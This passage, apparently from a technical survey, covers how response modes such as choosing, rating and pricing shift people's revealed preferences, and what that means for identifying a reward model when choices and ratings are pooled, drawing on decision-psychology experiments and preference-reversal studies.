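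The number of shared options needed depends on the form of the link. If the link is a straight line, two shared options with different rewards fix its slope and offset, and a third tests whether it is straight. If the link can be any monotone curve, the data fix it only at the rewards of the shared options. For example, if two shared options with rewards of 0.2 and 0.8 get average ratings of 3 and 7 out of 10, an unrated option with a reward of 0.5 should average somewhere between 3 and 7, and the model cannot narrow that range. With no shared options, the data do not determine how far to shift or stretch one scale relative to the other. The analyst could still align the scales through the options' attributes, but only by assuming that people weight the attributes the same way in both modes, which is the point in dispute.

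The comparisons also have to connect the options. The standard condition, which Yamasaki cites, is that for every split of the options into two groups, some option in the second group has beaten some option in the first at least once. Otherwise the difference in reward between the two groups can be undetermined, or its estimate can grow without limit. Ratings can connect two groups that nobody has compared. With a straight-line link, two precise average ratings in one group determine the line, and one in the other group then determines that group's rewards relative to the first.

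Skalse and colleagues prove in general that combining two kinds of data narrows down the reward further than either kind does alone, provided that each rules out some rewards the other allows. But their theorem assumes that the relationship between each kind of data and the reward is known, and every free parameter in that relationship reduces the gain.

### Shared weights and deviations

In the reweighting model, the data fix how people trade accuracy against style in each mode, but they do not fix a common preference behind the modes. To look for one, the analyst can split each mode's weights into shared weights and a deviation:

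r_m = Σ_k (w_k + d_mk) x_k.

Now she adds any number δ_k to the shared weight w_k and subtracts it from the deviation d_mk in every mode:

(w_k + δ_k) + (d_mk − δ_k) = w_k + d_mk.

Each mode keeps the same total weights, so the likelihood does not change. This holds for each attribute separately. More answers or options do not help, nor does another mode, because it adds K new deviations.

In the earlier example of two chatbot answers, suppose a company trains a chatbot to maximise the reward under the shared weights. The table gives the accuracy figure first and the style figure second.

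| Convention | Shared weights | Deviation in choices | Deviation in ratings | Reward of A | Reward of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices are true | 0.70, 0.30 | 0, 0 | −0.30, +0.30 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Ratings are true | 0.40, 0.60 | +0.30, −0.30 | 0, 0 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| Midpoint | 0.55, 0.45 | +0.15, −0.15 | −0.15, +0.15 | 0.63 | 0.69 |

All three rows fit the data equally well, but the chatbot learns to give answers like A under the first convention and answers like B under the other two. The midpoint ranks A and B in the same order as the rating weights do, so it is not a neutral compromise. The order switches at an accuracy weight of 0.625, so A ranks higher only if the shared weights lie more than three-quarters of the way from the rating weights to the choice weights.

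The shared weights can lie outside the range between the two modes' weights. Weights of −0.7 and −0.3, which would mean that accuracy and style lower the reward, fit just as well if the deviations are 1.4 and 0.6 in choices and 1.1 and 0.9 in ratings. To rule this out, the analyst needs a further assumption, such as a prior that favours small deviations or a judgement about which mode to trust.

If each mode also has a free scale, the difference between the modes' weights depends on how the analyst normalizes them. In the example, the weights add up to one in each mode. If she instead sets the weight of accuracy to 1, the weight of style rises from 0.43 in choices to 1.5 in ratings. If she sets the weight of style to 1, the weight of accuracy falls from 2.33 to 0.67. She can therefore tell from the data that people trade accuracy against style differently in the two modes, but not whether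 rating draws their attention away from accuracy or towards style.

The process-change model has a similar problem, because answers in a single mode cannot show whether people add or multiply. If s(p) and u(x) are positive, then

s(p)·u(x) = exp(log s(p) + log u(x)).

A monotone link can absorb the exponential, leaving a sum of two new functions. The two rules have different consequences only if the same s and u must account for both modes, as Mellers and colleagues assumed for their ratings and prices.

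### Counting parameters

The table below counts the parameters for K attributes and M modes, one for choices and the rest for ratings or prices. The reward is a weighted sum of the attributes, every mode has one noise parameter, and the links are linear. The counts assume that the options vary enough for the data to identify as many parameters as possible.

| Model | Parameters | Fixed by the data | With K = 6 and M = 3 |
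|---|---|---|---|
| Noise-only | K + M | K + M | 9 of 9 |
| Link | K + 3M − 2 | K + 3M − 3 | 12 of 13 |
| Reweighting, with links | K + KM + 3M − 2 | KM + 2M − 2 | 22 of 31 |
| Process-change, with links | K + 3M − 2, plus any in the rules | depends on the rules | |

In the link model, the data can identify every parameter except the common scale, which must be set by convention. In the reweighting model, K + M parameters must be set by convention: the K shared weights and one scale for each mode. The reweighting model also needs more data. Adding a rating mode to the link model takes only two rated options with different rewards, plus repeated answers to estimate the mode's noise. In the reweighting model, every mode needs at least K + 1 options, and no attribute can be an exact linear function of the others across those options, or the answers cannot separate the weights.

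### Whether simplicity can separate preferences from biases

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that choosing the simplest explanation of all the answers will not break the tie. They divide a person into a reward and a "planner", which stands for everything that turns the reward into behaviour, including all biases. In these terms, the mode deviations are part of the planner. Even if an observer knew exactly what the person would do in every situation, any reward would be compatible with this knowledge, because the planner might produce the same behaviour whatever the reward is.

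They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Three absurd explanations turn out to be very short:

- The person wants nothing, and the planner simply lists what she does.
- The person wants to do exactly what she does, and the planner carries it out.
- The person wants to avoid exactly what she does, and the planner always picks the worst action.

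Each of these three explanations needs little more than a description of the behaviour itself. Any explanation that reproduces the behaviour has to contain about that much, so these three are close to the shortest possible. Any sensible explanation also has an opposite of nearly the same length, in which both the reward and the planner change sign. Both fit the same behaviour, because someone who pursues a goal competently behaves just like someone who wants the reverse and consistently acts against their own aim.

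This ambiguity is worse than the usual ones. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that observing a person in two sufficiently different environments can identify the reward up to a constant, but that result assumes a known planner. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that more environments need not help if the planner is unknown. Whatever a system then does, its loss under some reward that is still possible will be at least half the worst-case loss.

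The last step of their argument is weaker. They conjecture that the sensible explanation is considerably longer than the absurd ones, because it has to specify which parts of the behaviour are biases and how strong they are. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. A sensible explanation has to include the size of each effect and classify it as a mistake. But human behaviour is complicated, and a long explanation may still be the shortest one that produces it. The same reasoning also seems to imply that simplicity is useless in physics, which few people accept. Physicists divide the world into laws and starting conditions, and there too an absurd alternative exists, a "law" that lists everything that ever happens.

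The physics comparison does not remove the problem of the reversed sign, however. The follow-up post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* explains that if two physical theories always make the same predictions, it makes no practical difference which is right. It does matter for preferences, because a system that maximises a reward and one that maximises its negative do opposite things.

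Armstrong and Mindermann propose adding "normative assumptions", which are assumptions about the reward or the planner that no observation can supply. They argue that people must share some of these assumptions, because people often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational. Another follow-up, *normative assumptions need not be complex*, shows that such an assumption can be much simpler than the reward it picks out. Its example is a short program that searches an artificial agent's code for a part that assigns numbers to histories and a part that chooses actions by those numbers. If the program finds both, it returns the first part as the reward. It would find nothing in a human brain, so finding a person's reward would take a more elaborate program.

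Examining how a decision is made can also separate explanations that behaviour cannot. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice calls a bet at poker. She may want the money and judge from the cards that she will win, or she may want to flatter her opponent Bob by losing and judge from his confidence that he will win. These opposite motives lead to the same call. If Alice were a computer program, we could tell from the code whether she had assessed the cards or Bob, provided that the variables mean what their names suggest. For feedback modes, the equivalent would be evidence of how a person arrives at a rating, since more ratings would not help.

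An analyst could also use cases in which the reward is already known. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes research on professional tennis players that takes their reward to be 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it. Given this reward, the researchers could estimate how servers believed their choice of serve affected their chances. An analyst of feedback could likewise include some options whose value she had fixed in advance, for example by paying people a set amount for each point of accuracy and style. Each mode's deviation would then show up directly as an error. To correct the other answers, she would have to assume that the same deviation applies to options whose value she doesn't know.

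## Laboratory experiments on what the response mode changes

Psychologists have long studied why people rank the same options differently when the response mode changes. Some experiments suggest that the mode changes how much each attribute counts, and others suggest that it changes the rule people use to combine the attributes. A monotone link alone cannot explain either result, because it never reverses an order.

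### Choosing and matching

Tversky and colleagues compared choosing with matching, a task in which people fill in a missing number to make two options equally good. One of their problems concerned two road safety programmes for Israel, where about 600 people died in traffic accidents each year.

| | Deaths per year | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Programme X | 500 | $55 million |
| Programme Y | 570 | $12 million |

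Of the people who saw all four numbers, 67% chose programme X, which saves more lives. Others saw the problem with one cost missing and filled in the cost that would make the two programmes equally good. Someone who answers $40 million for X, for instance, must prefer Y when X costs $55 million. By this reasoning, only 4% of the people who did this matching task preferred X. In another problem, people compared two candidates for an engineering job in which technical knowledge mattered more than human relations. About two-thirds chose the candidate with more technical knowledge, but only about a third favoured that candidate in the matching task.

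This pattern is the prominence effect: the more important attribute has more influence on choices than on matches. To describe such shifts, Tversky and colleagues proposed a hierarchy of models. For an option with attributes x and y, the more general model gives each mode m its own scale for each attribute:

r_m = F_m(x) + G_m(y).

Contingent weighting is the special case in which the modes share the scales and differ only in the weights:

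r_m = a_m F(x) + b_m G(y).

This is the reweighting model, with scales that may be curved. The general model can describe more, but it does not predict when the scales will change, as Mellers and colleagues object.

One explanation of the prominence effect is that choosing requires no arithmetic. People can pick the option that is better on the most important attribute, whereas matching forces them to work out how much of one attribute makes up for a loss in the other. If so, other tasks that require a quantity should produce results like those of matching. Fischer and Hawkins (1993), in *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect*, tested this with options that differed on two attributes, such as price and quality. People favoured the option with more of the important attribute more often when they chose, or judged how strongly they preferred one option, than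 when they matched or stated a value in money. Ratings fell in between. *Goal-Based Construction of Preferences* instead attributes the effect to the task's goal, with people giving more weight to the important attribute when they have to tell options apart than when they have to make them equal.

On either account, an analyst who pools choices and ratings should expect the most important attribute to count for more in the choices.

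### Answers in the same units as an attribute

The units in which people answer can also shift the weights. Slovic, Griffin and Tversky, in *Compatibility Effects in Judgment and Choice*, proposed that an attribute gets more weight when it has the same form as the answer, which is called scale compatibility. Converting one form into another takes extra mental work, and a question about dollars may draw attention to dollar figures.

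In their first study, 77 students made predictions rather than stating preferences. They read two facts about each of twelve large American companies: market value in 1986, in billions of dollars, and profit rank in 1987. Half predicted each company's 1987 market value in dollars, and the other half predicted its rank by market value that year. Both groups had the same information and were predicting the same thing, so they should have put the companies in the same order. But the 1986 dollar figure had a relative weight of .64 in the dollar predictions and only .32 in the rank predictions. When one company had the higher 1986 market value and another had the better profit rank, students answering in dollars put the first company ahead 72% of the time, compared with 39% for students answering in ranks.

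A $75 prize for the best predictions gave these students a reason to be accurate. The form of the answer can therefore change the weights even when people are estimating a fact rather than forming a preference.

People may start from the number that is already in the right units and adjust it too little, as Lichtenstein and Slovic suggested for prices in 1971. Slovic and colleagues tested this with predictions of how well students would do in a history course, based on a grade in one course and a class rank in another. People who predicted grades favoured the student with the better grade 58% of the time, against 42% for people who predicted ranks. New participants then said which of two students would get the higher grade, or the higher rank, without writing down a number. The gap shrank from 16 percentage points to 7, so insufficient adjustment can be only part of the explanation.

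For gambles, scale compatibility implies that the prize should count for more in prices than in choices. Let P be the chance of winning a prize of X dollars. Suppose people choose the bet with the larger log P + α log X, but their prices rank bets by log P + β log X. If setting a price draws attention to money, β should be larger than α. In *The causes of preference reversal*, Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman fitted both numbers to each of 179 people's answers, and β was larger for 87% of them.

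The sure amount that is as good as a bet is then

X·P^(1/α) in choices, and X·P^(1/β) in prices.

The two amounts are nearly the same when P is close to 1 and far apart when P is small. If we ignore the small losses in the 1971 pair of bets and assume, for illustration, that α is 0.7 and β is 1, the safe bet is worth $3.83 in choices and $3.88 in prices, while the long shot is worth $3.00 in choices and $4.96 in prices. Almost all of the reversal happens because people overprice the long shot.

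Tversky and colleagues checked this by adding a third option, a sure amount of cash between the two prices. Suppose someone chooses the safe bet over the long shot, but prices the safe bet at $3.50 and the long shot at $6. If she would rather have $5 than the long shot, she has overpriced the long shot. If she would rather have the safe bet than $5, she has underpriced the safe bet. If neither is true, her choices are circular. Overpriced long shots accounted for most of the reversals, while underpriced safe bets alone and circular choices each accounted for less than 10%.

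Two further studies by Slovic and colleagues changed the options instead of the question. In one, 248 students chose between and priced bets with either cash prizes or non-cash prizes, such as cinema passes or a trip to Hawaii. They chose the safe bet about equally often with cash (63%) and non-cash prizes (66%). But they priced it higher only 33% of the time with cash prizes, compared with 54% with non-cash prizes, and the share of reversals fell from 41% to 24%. The other study used delayed payments with no risk, such as $1,600 in a year and a half or $2,500 in five years. Students chose the earlier payment 74% of the time but priced it higher only 25% of the time. When a new group rated the payments from 0 to 20 instead of pricing them, they rated the earlier payment higher 76% of the time and chose it 75% of the time.

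The agreement between ratings and choices suggests that judging options one at a time does not by itself change the weights. However, ratings of gambles tend to favour the safe bet even more strongly than choices do. Slovic and colleagues suggest that a scale from 0 to 100 resembles a scale of probabilities and so draws attention to the odds.

Their last study compared four ways of answering questions about the same 12 pairs of bets. Some of the 200 students matched the bets by filling in a missing probability. For example, they stated what chance of winning $125 would be as good as a 33 in 36 chance of winning $50. If the actual chance of winning $125 was 18 in 36, an answer above that meant the student preferred the safe bet. Others filled in a missing prize.

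| How people answered | Answers favouring the safe bet |
|---|---|
| Choosing | 76% |
| Filling in a probability | 73% |
| Filling in a prize | 49% |
| Pricing each bet | 37% |

Scale compatibility predicts the gap between the two kinds of matching. It also predicts that choices should fall between them, because a choice has no units, but they did not. Slovic and colleagues concluded that the prominence effect also contributed, with probability as the more important attribute. Before seeing these results, they had no reason to think that people care more about probability than about money, so this part of the explanation came after the fact, although separate studies support each effect. They also had no general way to measure how compatible an attribute is with an answer, and relied on cases where the difference seemed obvious.

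The best evidence that attention shifts comes from recording what people look at while they decide. Slovic and colleagues describe a computer experiment in which participants could look at only one part of a bet at a time. Participants spent a larger share of their time on the prizes when pricing bets than when choosing between them. The difference was especially large when their prices and choices favored different bets, and it vanished when both favored the same bet.

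### Which step of a judgement changes

Trade-offs can change without a change in weights. In the scheme of Mellers and colleagues, the change could arise when people perceive the attributes (H), combine them (C) or turn the result into an answer (J). Each theory of preference reversals places the change at a different step and makes a different prediction about ratings and prices.

| Theory | What the mode changes | Prediction for ratings and prices |
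|---|---|---|
| Link model | J, in the same way for every gamble | Both put the gambles in the same order |
| Expression theory | J, in a different way for each gamble | The orders agree once each answer becomes a fraction of its own response range |
| Contingent weighting | H, through the weights only | Each attribute's scale stretches or shrinks but keeps its shape |
| Change-of-process theory | C, from adding to multiplying | The scales behind prices are logarithms of the scales behind ratings |

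Goldstein and Einhorn proposed expression theory in 1987. It changes only J but can still produce reversals, because its link for prices depends on the prize.

To separate these predictions, an experimenter has to vary the odds and the prize independently. Mellers and colleagues point out that Tversky and colleagues had not done so in their comparison of ratings and prices, so a change in weights, scales or rules could have produced those results.

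Mellers and colleagues therefore combined six chances of winning, from .05 to .94, with six prizes, from $3 to $56.70. Both the chances and the prizes rose by a roughly constant ratio, so many of the 36 gambles had nearly the same expected value despite very different odds. Each gamble appeared as a spinner with a black region for winning and a grey region for getting nothing. Two groups of about 40 students rated how attractive the gambles were, and two other groups stated the most they would pay to play them. One rating group and one pricing group saw the 36 gambles mixed with 195 mostly poor ones, and the other two groups saw them mixed with 195 mostly good ones.

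The average ratings formed nearly parallel lines, so a larger prize added about as many points to an unlikely gamble as to a likely one. The lines for the average prices spread apart, so a larger prize added more to the price of a likely gamble. In a set of mostly poor gambles, raising the prize from $9.70 to $56.70 added about $3 to the price when the chance of winning was .09 and about $30 when it was .94. The answers of the great majority of students depended on both the odds and the prize, so the parallel lines did not come from averaging one half who looked only at the odds with another half who looked only at the prize.

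Among 55 pairs of gambles with about the same expected value, Mellers and colleagues counted how often the gamble with the better odds got the higher average rating while the one with the larger prize got the higher average price. This expected reversal occurred in 41% of the pairs when most other gambles were poor and 55% when most were good. The opposite reversal occurred in 2% and 9%. The expected reversals include the earlier example of a .94 chance of $3 and a .05 chance of $56.70. In 170 pairs with unequal expected values, the expected reversal occurred in 13% and 14%, and the opposite in 2% and 1%.

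By contrast, the surrounding gambles shifted the ratings but hardly changed their order, and they barely affected the prices. Mellers and colleagues explain the shift with range-frequency theory, in which a rating depends partly on where an option lies between the best and the worst and partly on its rank among the others.

### Testing the theories on the order of the gambles

Expression theory failed its test because the order of the gambles' shortfalls from the top of the response range differs between ratings and prices. For example, when the chance of winning was .09, raising the prize from $9.70 to $56.70 reduced the shortfall in ratings from 0.75 to 0.46 of the scale, but slightly increased the shortfall in prices, from 0.91 to 0.93 of the prize.

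The test of contingent weighting uses four gambles. These are the average answers from students who saw them among mostly poor gambles:

| | Average rating | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| .29 chance of $3 | 23.03 | $0.85 |
| .09 chance of $9.70 | 20.35 | $0.88 |
| .29 chance of $17.50 | 37.98 | $3.98 |
| .09 chance of $56.70 | 42.95 | $3.90 |

Both comparisons set an option with a .29 chance against one with a .09 chance. In the first comparison, the option with the better odds gets the higher rating but the lower price, and the reverse happens in the second. More weight on money in prices could explain the first reversal but would make the second harder to explain.

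No choice of weights can produce both. Let S be the step from .09 to .29 on the probability scale, A the step from $3 to $9.70 on the money scale, and B the step from $17.50 to $56.70. If ratings give probability a weight of w and money a weight of v, the ratings in the table require

wS > vA and vB > wS, and therefore B > A.

The prices, with weights w′ and v′, require

w′S < v′A and v′B < w′S, and therefore B < A.

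Both modes share the scale that steps A and B belong to, so the steps cannot have opposite orders in the two modes. This holds for any increasing scales of money and probability and any strictly increasing link.

The contradiction disappears if people add in one mode and multiply in the other, because adding depends on differences between values and multiplying depends on ratios. Mellers and colleagues estimated the four prizes' values at 1.54, 3.99, 5.81 and 11.67. The step from 5.81 to 11.67 is larger than the step from 1.54 to 3.99 as a difference (5.86 against 2.45) but smaller as a ratio (2.01 against 2.59).

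The two price differences in the table are only 3 and 8 cents, which is weak evidence for a theory when each price is an average over about 40 people. However, Mellers and colleagues found the same kind of conflict for steps in probability, and among the students who saw mostly good gambles. They also estimated the scales from all 36 gambles. For both money and probability, plotting the price scale against the rating scale gave a roughly logarithmic curve, whereas contingent weighting requires a straight line.

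They then fitted one set of subjective values to all four groups, treating ratings as sums of these values and prices as products. The model used 22 parameters to fit 144 averages and left at most 1.4% of the variance unexplained in any group. In the fitted model, the .94 chance of $3 has a higher value than the .05 chance of $56.70 when people add (21.1 versus 15.6), but a lower one when they multiply (1.45 versus 2.22). The predicted prices are $1.76 and $3.10, close to the $2.03 and $3.12 that students gave.

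A defender of changed weights could adopt the more general model, in which each mode has its own scales, and these data cannot rule it out. Mellers and colleagues reply that it would be a coincidence if the scales in the two modes differed by a logarithm, exactly as a switch from adding to multiplying requires. The links would also need just the right shapes to make ratings parallel and prices fan out. Because this is an argument from simplicity, they looked for predictions that only their theory makes.

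### Losses, zeros and a change of rule within ratings

In their second experiment, each of the 60 gambles had a prize and a loss. There were again four groups of students, who rated the gambles from −80 to 80 or stated what they would pay to play the good ones and to avoid the bad ones. The theory extends to such gambles by assuming that raters add the odds, the value of the prize and the value of the loss, while people who set prices weight the prize and the loss by their probabilities. The lines for odds and prizes were again nearly parallel in ratings and fanned out in prices.

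Adding can lead people to rate a gamble above one with a much higher expected value. One gamble gave an 80% chance of winning $5.40 and otherwise lost $5.40, so it was worth $3.24 on average. A second gave a 40% chance of winning $56.70 and otherwise lost $5.40, so it was worth $19.44 on average. Among the students who gave ratings, 59% put the first gamble higher and 29% the second. Among those who gave prices, 26% put the first higher and 66% the second. The theory left about 2.5% of the variance unexplained. This time the surrounding gambles affected prices as well as ratings, changing prices by about $1.46 on average.

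But adding implies, absurdly, that a 90% chance of winning nothing is more attractive than a 10% chance of winning nothing, because the odds of "winning" are better. Mellers and colleagues suspected that students kept adding because the first two experiments included no such gambles. In the third experiment everyone gave ratings. One group of 49 saw gambles with either a gain or a loss, and another group of 60 also saw gambles with prizes at or near zero.

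Mellers and colleagues plotted each student's ratings and sorted the students by whether the lines looked parallel, as adding implies, or fanned out, as multiplying implies. In the first group, 67% had parallel lines and 21% had fanned lines, compared with 37% and 63% in the second. The sorting was done by eye, but the two kinds of student also ranked particular gambles differently. Among students with parallel lines, 70% rated a .94 chance of $3 above a .17 chance of $56.70, while 66% of those with fanned lines rated the second gamble higher, as most people do when they set prices.

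This result favours a change of rule over a change of scales, because a change of scales would not explain why zero prizes reversed the order of other gambles. It is also evidence against a fixed rule for each mode, since these students all answered on the same rating form, yet the rule depended on the person and on the other options. A rule fitted to ratings of one set of options may therefore misorder the same options when they appear in another set.

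### The same people in every mode

The first two experiments compared ratings with prices between groups, and mostly by averages, which can reverse even if no individual's preferences do. In a companion study, Mellers and colleagues had each of 48 students rate 36 gambles, state buying and selling prices for them, and judge how strongly they preferred one gamble to another in 225 pairs. In the 55 pairs with equal expected value, the median answers favored the gamble with the better odds in 89% of pairs for ratings, 60% for direct comparisons, 25% for buying prices and 2% for selling prices.

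The median student also reversed often, making the expected reversal between ratings and selling prices in 51% of the pairs and the opposite one in 2%. Mellers and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 24 students who had money at stake. For each of the rating and pricing tasks, they drew two gambles and played the one the student had ranked higher, so students had an incentive to rank the gambles the same way each time. The medians were still 45% and 2%. In a third experiment, with 40 students and gambles that could only lose money, the pattern was almost a mirror image. Each student answered only once per task, however, so these figures do not establish majority reversals.

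Mellers and colleagues also tested whether subjective values stay the same across modes by fitting the models for all four tasks twice, once with separate values for each task and once with shared values. With shared values, the unexplained variance summed over the four tasks rose from 7% to 9% for gains and from 12% to 18% for losses. Shared values therefore describe gains almost as well as separate ones, but the case for them is weaker for losses.

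The direct comparisons brought a different problem, because no single value per gamble could explain them. Consider these three gambles:

- Gamble 1: a .52 chance of $3.
- Gamble 2: a .05 chance of $31.50.
- Gamble 3: a .09 chance of $17.50.

The median student preferred the first gamble to the second by 10 points and the second to the third by 22. If these judgements reflected differences in a single value, the preference for the first over the third would have to be at least 22 points, but it was only 12. About a third of the 400 possible triples broke this rule in each of the two experiments on gains. Mellers and colleagues suggest that people give less weight to an attribute on which two gambles are similar. The second and third gambles both have poor odds, so the larger prize decides between them. If so, the weights depend on the pair of gambles as well as the response mode, and even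 a model fitted only to choices could need more than one reward per option.

Prices can also rank lotteries differently depending on the point of view of the person setting them. Birnbaum, Coffey and colleagues (1992), in *Utility Measurement*, found this when they asked people to judge lotteries as buyers, as sellers and as neutral judges of a fair price. In an example reported by Mellers and colleagues, sellers asked an average of $48.50 for an even chance of $96 or nothing, and $44.60 for an even chance of $42 or $48. Buyers offered $32.17 and $40.94 for the same two lotteries. Every answer was in dollars and every lottery had even odds, so scale compatibility cannot explain the reversal. Birnbaum's explanation is that sellers give more weight to the better outcome and buyers to the worse one.

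Some prices are plainly mistakes. In another experiment that Mellers and colleagues describe, people put a higher price on a 95% chance of $96 and otherwise nothing than on a 95% chance of $96 and otherwise $24. The second gamble is at least as good whatever happens, and people preferred it in direct choices. An analyst can therefore trust the choices over the prices here without asking people about their deeper preferences, but can't make the same check with the usual pairs of bets.

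A later study by Mellers, Weber and colleagues, *Utility invariance despite labile preferences*, used apartments instead of gambles. People chose between apartments and also rated them. As in Fischer and Hawkins's experiments, the attribute that people judged more important had a greater effect on choices than on ratings. Mellers, Weber and colleagues could explain the results by keeping subjective values the same in both modes and letting either the weights or the strategy change.

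## Experiments that test whether noise alone produces reversals

Most experiments described so far asked each person each question once, so they cannot establish majority reversals. Later experimenters repeated both tasks with the same people, and economists worked out which reversals a person with one stable utility would make by accident.

### A fixed utility with random answers

The economist Blavatskyy proposed one such model in 2009, which adds randomness in people's answers to ordinary expected utility. Collins and James tested it in *Response mode and stochastic choice together explain preference reversals* (2015). Suppose a safe bet gives an 80% chance of $10 and a long shot gives a 20% chance of $40, and both otherwise pay nothing. To a person who values every dollar equally, each bet is worth $8.

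To choose, she sets aside what the bets have in common, which is a 20% chance of $10. Beyond that, the safe bet offers a further 60% chance of $10, worth $6, and the long shot offers a 20% chance of a further $30, also worth $6. If a and b are the advantages of options A and B over the common part, the probability of choosing A is

P(A over B) = a^α / (a^α + b^α).

Collins and James fitted this version. When α is 0, she picks either bet with equal probability, and when α is large, she almost always picks the better one. If one bet is at least as good as the other in every respect, she never picks the worse bet, because it has no advantage.

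To set a price, she behaves as if she were choosing between the bet and every possible sure amount. The chance that her price is at most x is the chance that she would take x dollars for sure instead of the bet. A sure x dollars and the long shot have a 20% chance of x in common, so when α is 1,

P(price of the long shot ≤ x) = 0.8x / (0.8x + 0.2(40 − x)).

At x = 10 this is 57%, so 43% of her prices for the long shot exceed the most the safe bet can pay. She also gives very low prices to the long shot more often than to the safe bet, which offsets most of the effect. The table compares her with a risk-averse person who values x dollars at √x.

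| | Values every dollar equally | Risk averse |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses the safe bet | 50% | 75% |
| Prices the long shot higher | 55% | 34% |
| Usual reversal: chooses the safe bet, prices the long shot higher | 27% | 25% |
| Opposite reversal | 23% | 17% |

The usual reversals outnumber the opposite ones in both columns, although neither person's utility depends on the response mode.

The model makes a stricter prediction about repeated answers. For a bet with a chance p of winning y, a price is equally likely to fall above or below x when the two advantages are equal:

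(1 − p)·u(x) = p·(u(y) − u(x)), and therefore u(x) = p·u(y).

Her median price is thus the sure amount with the same expected utility as the bet. She also chooses the bet with the higher expected utility more than half the time. If she is nearly indifferent, she can still choose the safe bet slightly more than half the time and price the long shot higher slightly more than half the time. But her median prices and majority choices never rank the two bets in opposite orders.

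Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and Garagnani use a different model of noise in *Stochastic choice and preference reversals*, a University of Zurich working paper. In their model, noise and risk aversion alone produce more of the opposite reversals than the usual ones, and the usual pattern requires people to overprice long shots. In their data, a larger pricing bias strengthened the usual pattern and greater risk aversion strengthened the opposite one. They conclude that earlier research underestimated the original effect. That makes sense if noise produces more of the opposite reversals, because even equal numbers of the two would then indicate a bias. Knowing which reversal is more common therefore isn't enough to tell whether noise alone is responsible, unless the analyst also knows what form the noise takes.

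### Errors in answers and changes in preferences

Bhatia and Loomes distinguish answer noise from preference noise. With answer noise, a person's utility stays fixed, but her answer sometimes doesn't match it. With preference noise, her utility changes from one question to the next, and each answer matches her utility at that moment.

Preference noise and answer noise predict different choices when one option is plainly better, such as a 70% chance of $42 against a 25% chance of $40. Under preference noise alone, nobody picks the second bet, because everyone who likes money prefers the first at every moment. Under the usual kind of answer noise, which depends only on the gap in utility, people would pick the second bet far more often than they do. In Collins and James's experiment, 6.7% of participants chose it. Bhatia and Loomes report that models with both kinds of noise fit choices best.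 Blavatskyy's model has only answer noise, which disappears when one option is plainly better.

An analyst who allows for answer noise alone can mistake preference noise for a different attitude to risk. Bhatia and Loomes simulated people with both kinds of noise and fitted a model with only answer noise. Risk-neutral people appeared risk averse, and very risk-averse people appeared less risk averse than they were. If someone's preferences fluctuate more when setting prices than when choosing, fitting prices and choices separately could therefore give two different attitudes to risk, even if the person's average attitude is the same in both.

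Preference noise can also produce lopsided reversals, as the examples with changing moods showed. However, Braga notes that the mixtures of preferences that explain this lopsided pattern cannot explain why, in some experiments, the two kinds of reversal became equally common after repetition and feedback. Different mixtures can, but only if people's preferences changed during the experiment.

### Prices and probabilities across a grid of bets

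If noise causes reversals, changing the form of the answer should change which kind is more common. When people state prices, noise can make the price of a long shot much too high. When they instead state what chance of a large prize would be as good as a bet, noise can raise the answer more for the safe bet, because a sensible answer can be anything up to that bet's own high chance of winning. Noise should then favour the opposite reversals. Collins and James report that in a 2007 experiment by Butler and Loomes, prices led to 50% usual and 1% opposite reversals, while probability answers led to 5% usual and 18% opposite ones. But scale compatibility also predicts a shift in this direction.

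Collins and James tried to measure how much of the effect noise can explain. Each of their 60 participants made 90 decisions, and one decision, drawn at random, determined the payment. They used two main procedures besides choices:

- For prices, a participant owned a bet and named the lowest amount she would sell it for. She sold at a randomly drawn offer if the offer was high enough. Her answer affected whether she sold but not what she received, so it paid her to be honest.
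- For probabilities, she owned some cash and named the lowest chance of a prize that she would accept in exchange. A random draw then set the chance on offer, and she swapped if it exceeded her answer.

In five pairs of bets, the safe bet paid $12 and the long shot paid $40. Across the pairs, the chance of winning fell from 93% to 62% for the safe bet and from 48% to 17% for the long shot. Another set of pairs kept the chances at 70% and 25% and varied the prizes. In a further procedure, participants stated the chance of winning $80 that would match a given bet. In another, they stated the chance of winning a smaller prize that would match a given bet on $80.

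Collins and James estimated α and attitude to risk for each person from the choices, the prices and the probabilities matched to cash. They then calculated how many reversals Blavatskyy's model predicts. The table gives percentages of all comparisons in each procedure.

| Answer | Usual, observed | Usual, predicted | Opposite, observed | Opposite, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price for a bet | 45.0 | 20.6 | 2.7 | 20.3 |
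| Probability matched to cash | 17.0 | 22.9 | 10.3 | 9.6 |
| Probability of a smaller prize | 7.7 | 4.6 | 32.7 | 36.8 |
| Probability of $80 | 15.7 | 15.6 | 16.0 | 16.5 |

Reversals occurred in 48% of comparisons with prices and 27% with cash-matched probabilities. The model predicts at least as many reversals as people made with the cash-matched probabilities, so noise is enough to explain those. With prices, it predicts less than half of the usual reversals people made and many times more opposite ones than they made. Collins and James conclude that reversals come from both random choice and a response-mode effect that the model leaves out.

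The model fits individual pairs less closely than it fits the totals. Its predictions in the last row match the results almost exactly, and Collins and James did not use those answers to estimate it, but errors in different pairs cancel out. For the pair with the largest prizes, 35% of comparisons were opposite reversals, compared with a predicted 15%. The two main procedures are also not exact mirror images. When participants match probabilities to cash, they build two bets from two cash amounts and then choose between them. They are consistent if they choose the bet that matches the larger amount, so each pair allows only one of the two kinds of reversal.

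In the supplement to their paper, Collins and James split the participants by how random their answers were. If noise caused the price reversals, the more consistent half should make few of them, with fairly similar numbers in each direction. In that half, reversals in the usual direction made up 37% of comparisons and reversals in the opposite direction 0.7%, while the model predicted 18% and 19%. The noisier half made more of both, 53% and 7%, so noise adds reversals, but the imbalance between the two directions does not depend on it.

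The individual estimates are also hard to reconcile with a noise-only model. Across people, α ranged from 0.57 to 6.33. The risk-aversion measure, which is 0 for someone who values every dollar equally and positive for someone risk averse, ranged from −0.39 to 0.56. Collins and James then estimated both numbers separately for each mode and compared the resulting rankings of participants.

| Rank correlation between | Risk aversion | α |
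|---|---|---|
| Prices and probabilities | −0.16 | 0.64 |
| Prices and choices | −0.03 | 0.38 |
| Probabilities and choices | −0.06 | 0.35 |

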